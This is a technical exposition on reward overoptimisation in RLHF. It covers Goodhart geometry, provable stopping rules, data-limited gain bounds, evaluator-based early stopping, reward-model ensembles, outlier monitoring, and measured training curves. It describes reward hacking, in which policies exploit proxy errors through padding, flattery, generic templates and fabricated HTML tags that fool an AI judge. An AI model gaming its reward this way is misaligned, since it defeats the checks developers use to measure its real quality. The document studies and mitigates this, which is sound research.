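On the idealised path through the three-response problem, true reward peaks at s = 2.84, so training should stop there. Finding that peak required the covariance between true and proxy reward, which developers cannot compute without the true reward. Two theories require less information, one only a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward, and the other the amount of data used to learn the proxy. Developers can also watch for signs of overoptimisation during training.

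### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains overoptimisation geometrically. It studies problems with finitely many states and actions, and represents each policy as a point v. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points of all possible policies fill a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Each corner is a policy that never randomises.

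A policy's expected reward is the inner product v · r, where r lists the reward for each action in each state. Training therefore moves v as far as it can in the direction of r without leaving the polytope. Only the component of r parallel to the polytope matters, because v cannot move in any other direction. For the proxy reward, r̂ₚ denotes this component. The angle φ between the parallel components of the proxy and true rewards measures how much the two rewards disagree. They rank all policies identically exactly when φ is zero.

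With a single prompt, v is the list of response probabilities, and with three responses the polytope is a triangle. Suppose a user can get a useless, concise or padded answer, with true rewards of 0, 3 and 2. The proxy favours length and gives them 0, 2 and 3, which puts it at an angle of 38° to the true reward. The policy starts with equal probabilities and follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest per unit of distance.

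| Point on the path | Useless | Concise | Padded | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Useless answer gone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, both better answers gain probability at the expense of the useless one, and the proxy and true rewards both rise. Once the useless answer has disappeared, the policy is on a side of the triangle and can raise the proxy reward only by replacing concise answers with padded ones, which lowers the true reward.

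Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation for larger problems. If φ is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, true reward rises until the policy reaches the first side. The policy has to turn there and again at each further side. Any of these turns can start a decline in true reward, and the risk grows as training continues.

### A provable stopping point

The stopping rule depends on the slope of a training step, which is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. Write R̂(π) for a policy's expected proxy reward. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ and any angle φ up to 90°, Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within φ of the proxy ranks π₁ above π₂ if and only if

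[R̂(π₂) − R̂(π₁)] / ‖v₂ − v₁‖ < sin φ · ‖r̂ₚ‖

(The paper allows angles up to 180°, but the statement fails above 90°, where the sine decreases again.)

The proof compares angles. A step lowers the true reward only if the angle between them is more than 90°. If the step is at an angle α to the proxy and the true reward is within φ of the proxy, the angle between the step and the true reward is at most α + φ. So the step can lower the true reward only if α > 90° − φ, or equivalently cos α < sin φ. The slope of the step is ‖r̂ₚ‖ · cos α, so multiplying both sides by ‖r̂ₚ‖ gives the inequality.

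A corollary turns the theorem into a stopping rule for training runs in which the slope decreases with each step, as it does under steepest ascent. The rule stops training at the first policy whose next step has a slope below sin φ · ‖r̂ₚ‖. According to the corollary, this policy has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy in the run, where the worst case is over all true rewards that lie within an angle φ of the proxy and whose parallel part has a given length.

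In the example, ‖r̂ₚ‖ is 2.16 and the threshold for φ = 38° is 1.34. The path's slope is 2.16 on the first leg and 0.71 on the second, so it falls below the threshold when the useless answer disappears. The rule stops training at that point, which is also where true reward peaks.

Stopping early can also be a mistake. True rewards of 0, 0.14 and 2.71 are at the same 38° angle to the proxy as the original true reward, but they describe people who do want the long answer. Stopping at the side of the triangle raises true reward by 0.73 in either case. Continuing to the end would raise it by only 0.33 under the original true reward, but by 1.76 under the alternative. The angle alone does not distinguish the two cases, so the rule stops before true reward can fall in either.

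### What the rule costs and what it must know

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, including grid worlds, decision trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at different angles to the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. The drop was larger and came earlier for proxies at wider angles. Since the rewards were random, the 19.3% does not estimate how often RLHF overoptimises.

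The stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in a task where the agent had to avoid falling off a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average there. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

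The rule needs an upper bound on φ. If the bound is too low, training can overoptimise as badly as it would without the rule. If it is too high, the rule is still safe but may stop training earlier than necessary. In the triangle, every bound between about 19° and 90° stops training at the same point, while any bound below 19° lets it run to the end. Someone who knows almost nothing about the true reward would set the bound at 90°, where the rule forbids every step that does not point exactly along the proxy, so training stops at the first side.

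Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could get a bound either by deriving it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data or by measuring the true reward directly on a sample, for instance by asking experts. They also propose collecting more feedback at the stopping point. Training pauses when the rule no longer guarantees the next step, and it resumes once developers have improved the proxy enough to make the bound sufficiently tight. This process leads to the true optimum if further feedback can shrink the bound to zero.

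For a language model, the angle is a poor measure of a proxy's quality. With a single prompt, cos φ is the correlation between true and proxy reward when every possible response has equal weight. In the business-plan example, this correlation is −0.5, so φ is 120° and the theorem gives no guarantee. Ordinary training still raises true reward at first because it barely changes the probability of the rare exploitative response. By contrast, steepest ascent in the triangle would shift probability to that response immediately. A real model has far more possible responses, nearly all of them gibberish, so the angle would mostly measure how well the two rewards correlate on gibberish.

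### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons can identify only moderately good responses, however much the policy is optimized. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out this limit as a function of the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K, the largest KL divergence that training may reach.

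In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the policy must choose a relevant one. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, while the trained policy has seen M comparisons between pairs that someone chose in advance. The average gain in true reward over the reference is then at most

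σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain in true reward, and the smaller one applies. The reference policy picks responses independently of their true reward, so the true reward of its response is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The earlier KL bound on reward error therefore also applies to true reward and limits the gain to σ√(2K).

The bound from the data starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives no gain on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best relevant response among those compared beats the overall mean (or zero, if none does). On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, so for any t > 0

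E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t · E[Z] is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side, which gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t gives σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The argument does not involve a reward model, so fitting one better could not beat the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper bound. If the M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, they determine the full ranking of those responses. For large K and M, optimising a suitable proxy then achieves at least about 1/√2 of that bound. The growth rate is the same with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, though the noise may take more comparisons to average out.

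### What ten times more data buys

The practical advice is to set the budget K near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one moves the policy further from the reference with no prospect of a higher gain and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

Suppose p is 0.01 and developers have 30,000 comparisons. Then pM is 300, the recommended budget is 5.7 nats, and the gain is limited to about 3.4σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget rises to 8.0 nats and the limit to 4.0σ, an improvement of 18%. Another tenfold increase raises the limit by a further 13%. If the budget stays at 5.7 nats, the limit does not rise, so extra data is useful only if the policy may also move further.

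The hard part is that developers cannot directly measure p, which describes how much the relevant responses for different prompts overlap, and therefore how well comparisons on one prompt inform answers to another. Each factor of ten in p changes the recommended budget by 2.3 nats. In the three-response problem, a change of that size can be the difference between the best policy and one worse than the starting point.

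The model also cannot produce the decline the advice is meant to prevent. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the average proxy reward always equals the average true reward, and optimising the proxy further may not help but is never harmful. The warning about large budgets therefore depends on real reward models being worse than this ideal. The theory leaves out any preference for flattery or length that all the labellers share, because it assumes that the labels reflect the true reward apart from random noise.

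### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain grows with M. Their gold model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model, labelled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they picked the response with the highest proxy reward among N candidates and varied N to find the highest gold reward. At N = 8,192, this selection has a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

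They then fitted the peak gain with the formula a + b·f(M), using four functions for f. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) with noiseless labels.

| Growth of peak gain | R², 0.6B proxy | R², 4B proxy |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.721 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.476 |

Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990). With noisy labels, where a third of the comparisons had a different outcome, it fitted slightly better than √(log M), at 0.954 against 0.951. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range and is close to a straight line in log M. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The experiments clearly show diminishing returns but only weakly support the exact formula.

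These fits describe the peak's height, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so they do not directly test the advice on K. The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training a new policy, and a model supplied all the labels. The gold rewards were not normally distributed, which suggests that the growth pattern does not depend closely on the assumption of normality.

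### Checking the policy with a trusted evaluator

The most direct way to find the peak is to periodically measure something close to the true reward. Developers can have experts, a stronger model or an exact checker score a sample of the policy's responses, and keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that scores best. The policy never trains on these scores, so it has little chance to learn to exploit errors that only the evaluator makes. Errors that the evaluator shares with the reward model are more dangerous, because training on the reward model already teaches the policy to exploit them.

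Real evaluations are noisy, so a single lower score may be due to chance. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending a run after two declines in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for computing clusters that run many training jobs at once, where stopping a bad run frees processors for others.

All their results come from simulated training curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40% it kept rising, apart from noise. The table compares three rules on these runs.

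| Stopping rule | Declining runs that it stopped | Healthy runs that it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two declines in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss rule does badly because the simulated loss levels off at the same stage in healthy and declining runs. Proxy reward would be no more useful, since by definition it keeps rising during overoptimisation.

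The simulation also gives a rough idea of how precise the checks must be. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 88.9% of declining runs and stopped 7.2% of healthy ones. At 0.12, the figures were 69.6% and 14.0%. If the score were a win rate near one half, 100 comparisons per check would give a standard error of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,500.

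The frequency of checks also matters. With a check after every 15% of the run, the rule can't stop training until another 30% of the run has passed after the best score. The delay uses extra computing time but doesn't reduce quality, because the developers still have the best checkpoint. With a check only every 30%, the rule hardly ever stopped a run early enough to save any computing time.

Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records. Their declining runs all have one clear peak, and the noise is independent from one check to the next. Real scores could drift slowly or fall for only a few kinds of prompt. A rule that stops training after two declines would also miss any later recovery, which the earlier example with a fourth response showed is possible in theory.

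### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can fit several reward models to the same comparisons, using different random seeds. The models should give similar scores where the data are plentiful, but their scores may diverge where the data are thin and they have to extrapolate. A growing spread in scores as the policy trains would suggest that it has moved beyond the data.

Coste and colleagues use this disagreement during training, by optimising the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for the variance of the scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports results for policies trained with both methods and with a plain average of the scores. All three reduced exploitative responses but did not eliminate them. These experiments test disagreement as part of the reward, not as a signal for when to stop. A policy trained to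 keep the spread low can learn to find responses that all the models overrate. Training does not create this incentive when developers only monitor the spread.

Even then, disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models. In the business-plan example, one wrong label could make every reward model fitted to the dataset overrate the exploitative response C by a similar amount.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

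Miao and colleagues look instead at how a reward model represents the policy's responses. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The training objective favours lists that predict people's preferences and penalises other information about the response.

To monitor a run, they first compute these lists for responses from the supervised model. They then measure how far each new response lies from the centre of that group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the group's spread in each direction and correlations between directions. If the group is normally distributed in 64 dimensions, its squared distances average 64, and 1% exceed about 93. A new response beyond that cut-off counts as an outlier. The warning signal is the share of outliers among the policy's responses, which should be about 1% at the start.

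In runs that trained the policy on a standard reward model, using four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately labelled responses as exploitative if they were severely repetitive, needlessly refused to answer or strayed from the question. On 15 datasets, the responses it labelled exploitative were consistently among the outliers.

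Miao and colleagues also used the signal to stop training Llama2-7B early on two datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policies had higher win rates than policies from a full run and policies trained with a KL penalty. These results come from real training runs, unlike the simulated results for EvalStop, but they cover only one model.

The method needs InfoRM or something like it, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably indicate exploitation. GPT-4's three criteria cover only conspicuous faults, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the method detects flattery or confident false claims. An outlier is only a response unlike the supervised model's, so a policy that learned to write much better answers could trigger the alarm, while one that collapsed onto a narrow but familiar style might not.

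### Which signals share the reward model's blind spots?

Whether a signal can detect a reward error depends on where the error came from. The table shows the expected results for three sources, which are inferred from how the signals work, not measured.

| Source of the error | Disagreement among reward models | Outliers in the representation | New labels from similar people | Evaluators without the bias |
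|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin data, which each model extrapolates differently | Detects it | Often detects it | Detect it | Detect it |
| A wrong label that every model learned from | May miss it | Often detects it | Detect it | Detect it |
| Labellers' shared liking for a common style | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Detect it |

Flattery is a typical case of the last kind. If labellers prefer mildly flattering answers, the reward models fitted to their choices will all score such answers highly. InfoRM will keep flattery in its representation because it helps to predict the labels. The supervised model already flatters users occasionally, so more flattery may not look unusual. New labellers with the same taste will report that the policy is still improving.

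Replacing them with AI judges may not help, since the leading judges share many of their errors. A better check measures something that the bias cannot affect. For the business plan, an evaluator could verify the figures in the answer against a reliable source, without judging how good the answer sounds.

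## What do measured training curves show?

The theory predicts the course of a whole training run, including where true reward peaks and what a KL penalty changes. Testing it requires measuring the true reward, the proxy reward and the KL divergence at many points during the run. Gao and colleagues published such measurements in 2022, and several later experiments copy their design.

### The 2022 experiment

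Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers, because human judgements at every point of a training curve would have cost too much. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and set the initial policy's average to 0. The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but it can't show whether the gold model itself matches what people want.

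They optimised against each proxy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes no parameters, and its KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted best were

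best-of-n: d(a − c·d)

PPO: d(a − c·log d)

where a and c are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the peak.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | a − 2c·d | a − c − c·log d |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2c) | exp(a/c − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4c) | c·exp(a/c − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | a/c | exp(a/c) |

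Best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the PPO formula after trying several alternatives on the measured curves, so its good fit to those curves is weaker evidence for it.

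Only averages over many prompts are this smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and the top response out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

### What moves the peak

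Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before gold reward fell. For PPO, a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while c shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on a/c, small changes in c shift it a lot. With a = 1, for example, lowering c from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 2.2.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but no simple formula described how a and c changed with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Aouad and colleagues later gave a formula for the effect of data, but it applies to selecting responses, not to training a policy.

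A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. One might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner, and an experiment with only two sizes can't rule out such a trend.

The PPO formula also predicts the benefit of refitting the reward model during training. Suppose developers refit it so that training consists of k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and a and c stay the same. The total gain is then

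k · (d/k) · (a − c·log(d/k)) = d(a − c·log d) + c·d·log k

so refitting adds c·d·log k. Ackermann and colleagues observed a gain of this kind when they trained a Pythia model to summarise. Their method matched PPO until the first refit, after 100,000 samples, and then improved while PPO stagnated.

### The sweep of KL coefficients

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient, using a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters, the same size as the policy. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased proxy reward but did not change gold reward, so it acted like early stopping.

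The penalised policies had a larger reward error than unpenalised policies at the same distance from the initial policy, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other PPO runs.

An identity from the analysis of the KL optimum helps to explain the higher proxy reward. Compare a trained policy π with the tilted policy π_s at the same KL divergence from the reference. Then

E[r̂ under π_s] − E[r̂ under π] = (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π_s)

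The tilted policy has the highest possible proxy reward at its distance, and the further another policy falls short of that reward, the further it is from the tilted one. The penalised runs had higher proxy reward, so they were closer to the idealised path. Without a penalty, nothing in training discourages changes that increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, and the penalty presumably removed some of these. The resulting gain in proxy reward consisted entirely of error, which the theory allows but doesn't predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also infers from the higher proxy reward that the penalised runs learned a different policy.

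Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on policy changes seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

In later sweeps, the penalty helped more. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF runs reached an average test reward of −2.86 without a penalty, −1.85 with a coefficient of 0.2 and −2.13 with 0.4. The paper attributes the low scores at small coefficients to unstable training. These results don't contradict the 2022 result, because *SuperHF* compares finished runs rather than policies at equal KL divergence.

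*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides more direct evidence that a penalty can do more than imitate early stopping. Every run in its chatbot experiments used early stopping, but the Qwen models trained with the penalty still had higher win rates against reference answers than those trained without it.

| Model size | No restraint | KL penalty |
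|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best.

Noise makes such comparisons harder. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward-model score against final KL divergence for PPO and another algorithm, each trained with a range of penalties. Even the proxy score did not change steadily with KL divergence, which the paper attributes to random variation in training. Such variation could easily hide a modest benefit from the penalty.

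### Why independent Gaussian error cannot cause the fall

Suppose that true reward and reward error are independent and normally distributed across responses. The average true reward of responses with proxy reward r̂ is then

E[r* | r̂] = E[r*] + k · (r̂ − E[r̂]), with k = Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(e))

This is the formula for regression to the mean. A response with a high proxy reward is usually both better than average and overrated. If the two variances are equal, k is one half, so responses that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, 1 point better than the mean. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal error confined to a very narrow range.

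Since k is always positive, selecting for higher proxy reward always raises true reward. The same assumptions give the whole curve for tilted policies. Write V for Var(r*) + Var(e), the variance of the proxy reward. Tilting with strength s raises the average proxy reward by s·V and costs s²·V/2 nats, so

rise in proxy reward = √(2V) · d

rise in true reward = k · √(2V) · d

If the error is independent, proxy reward and true reward both increase linearly with d, but true reward increases more slowly. Measured proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and the constant a to independent error. The constant c, which makes true reward fall, must have another cause.

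Correlation between error and true reward is not enough to make true reward peak either, if the two are jointly normal. In that case k becomes Cov(r*, r̂)/Var(r̂), which can be negative. But tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its covariances, so k stays fixed and true reward either rises throughout or falls from the start. True reward can peak only if its relationship with proxy reward changes as the policy moves.

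Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from responses unlike the reward model's training data. The straight line fitted to answer length in the earlier example fails in this way. The regression formula cannot confirm this explanation, because errors that are independent of true reward can also eliminate the gains if their tails are heavy enough.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

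Direct alignment methods such as DPO skip the reward model. They fit the policy to the comparisons and treat β · log(π/π_ref) as its implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones.

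Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many runs with a low β performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference policy. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even when training doesn't involve sampling responses from the policy to find high-scoring ones.

Policy size made a large difference, unlike in the 2022 experiment. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference and overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy therefore comes with a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues found to help.

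Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in smaller models. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. The accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs also poorly predicted the win rate among models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 PPO formula to their win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so these curves give no reason to prefer its logarithmic term.

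### Rubrics and AI judges

For tasks such as medical advice, developers now often write a list of criteria for each prompt and have an AI judge check which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on such rewards. Every 20 steps, they had two judges grade the policy on a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, gave the proxy score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold score. Sonnet cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training response.

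On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

| Model size | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
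|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

A constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but could not make one score fall while the other rises. A gold judge whose errors grew during training could produce this pattern, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. They found that the policy increasingly used a template, which satisfies generic criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

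Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. Before GRPO divides by the spread of scores, this changes the size of the average update but not its direction, so the theory of averaged updates predicts little change in the path. In the 8-billion-parameter science run, however, 50% dropout raised the late gold score from 50.4% to 57.4%, while the proxy score on the same benchmark stayed at about 87%. Dropout hardly changed the peaks but reduced the decline that followed. They suggest that dropout adds the most noise to updates that depend on a single criterion, but do not claim to have established the mechanism.

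*Gradient Regularization* offers a cleaner comparison because its experiments use the same mathematics problems with an exact checker and with an AI judge. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The policy also had 1.5 billion parameters and started at 37.5% accuracy.

| Training reward | Final accuracy, no restraint | Final accuracy, KL penalty |
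|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AI judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty made almost no difference with the exact checker, but it prevented a collapse with the judge. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *ViCo*, found a similar split when they trained a model to write code that reproduces charts. When the reward came from an automatic comparison of layout, text and colours, it rose together with a separate evaluation. When it came from an AI judge, it soon nearly reached its maximum while the evaluation stayed low. On simple charts, the judge's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the automatic comparison. A positive correlation on a fixed set of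 charts therefore did not guarantee that training on the judge would work.

### When the two rewards do not separate

Lambert reproduces a curve from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each part. They trained the policy on the first model and monitored it with the second. Both scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Some runs end before such a separation becomes visible. The test can also miss biases that the labellers share, because both models learned from the same pool of labels.

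An exact checker removes reward error, but scores on new problems can still lag behind training scores. Ghosh and colleagues trained three language models on school mathematics problems with exact marking and a weak KL penalty of β = 0.005. In the best case, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 16 answers per problem, training and held-out reward approached their plateaus at about the same rate for most of the run. For the two larger models, with four answers per problem, held-out reward lagged behind training reward throughout. They class this lag as reward hacking, but they marked both sets of problems with the same exact rule, so failure to generalise to new problems is a more natural explanation.

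Held-out accuracy can even fall for this reason. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model trained without regularization on harder mathematics problems lost accuracy on difficult test questions after step 250 but kept improving on the easiest ones. A falling test score is therefore evidence of reward error only if the proxy's score on the same test answers would have risen, as it did in the rubric runs.

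### Theory against the curves

The table compares the measured patterns with the idealised theory, in which training moves through tilted policies of increasing strength.

| Measured pattern | What the theory says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising | The covariance between the two rewards can change from positive to negative | Explained |
| All KL coefficients give the same curve of gold reward against KL | The penalty changes only the endpoint and the speed | Explained |
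| The penalty prevents collapse under a flawed judge but hardly matters with an exact checker | The penalty limits how far the policy can follow reward error | Explained |
| The penalty raises proxy reward at a given KL | Other policies at the same distance can have a lower proxy reward | Permitted |
| Policies of two sizes peak at almost the same KL | The peak depends on the reference policy and the errors in the proxy | Permitted |
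| The PPO curve contains a logarithm | No such form follows from the theory | Missed |
| PPO needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain | Every method that follows the path should need the same KL | Missed |
| Rubric dropout reduces the late decline | Noise that leaves the average update unchanged should not change the path | Missed |

The theory can explain the best-of-n formula only near the start. Expanding the tilted policy for small s gives a true reward of a·d minus a multiple of d², but almost any smooth curve looks like a quadratic over a short distance. The expansion does not explain why the formula still held at 10 nats.

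The logarithmic formula cannot be exact near the start, because its slope there is infinite. If gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than 1.41·d. With a = 1 and c = 0.4, the formula exceeds this limit when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but the modified formula extrapolated substantially worse.

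The measured declines are also more gradual than in the three-response problem, where true reward returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the KL divergence of the peak. That problem has only one prompt and one exploit. With many prompts, the policy would find exploits at different times, which could explain the more gradual decline but not the particular formula.

The dependence on the optimiser is a more serious problem. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The tilted policy at the same KL divergence scores 3.44, so best-of-n stays close to the idealised path. PPO used far more KL divergence for the same gain, so it was far from that path. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that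 KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise.

Even one method's curve can change shape with the details of training. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) spread the reward over the tokens of a response and achieved a higher proxy reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL divergence. The standard run's curve had a hook, because its KL divergence rose above its final value and then fell back. On the idealised path with small steps, KL divergence approaches its final value from below, so a hook requires large steps, momentum or another departure from that path. Stopping the run when it first reached a target KL divergence would have ended it too early.

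These curves test the theory's account of how the policy changes during training better than its account of where the policy converges. In the 2022 runs without a penalty, KL divergence was still growing when the measurements ended, and only the runs with stronger penalties levelled off. When the rubric runs stopped at 600 steps, gold reward was below its peak, but there was no evidence that the policy had reached a fixed point.
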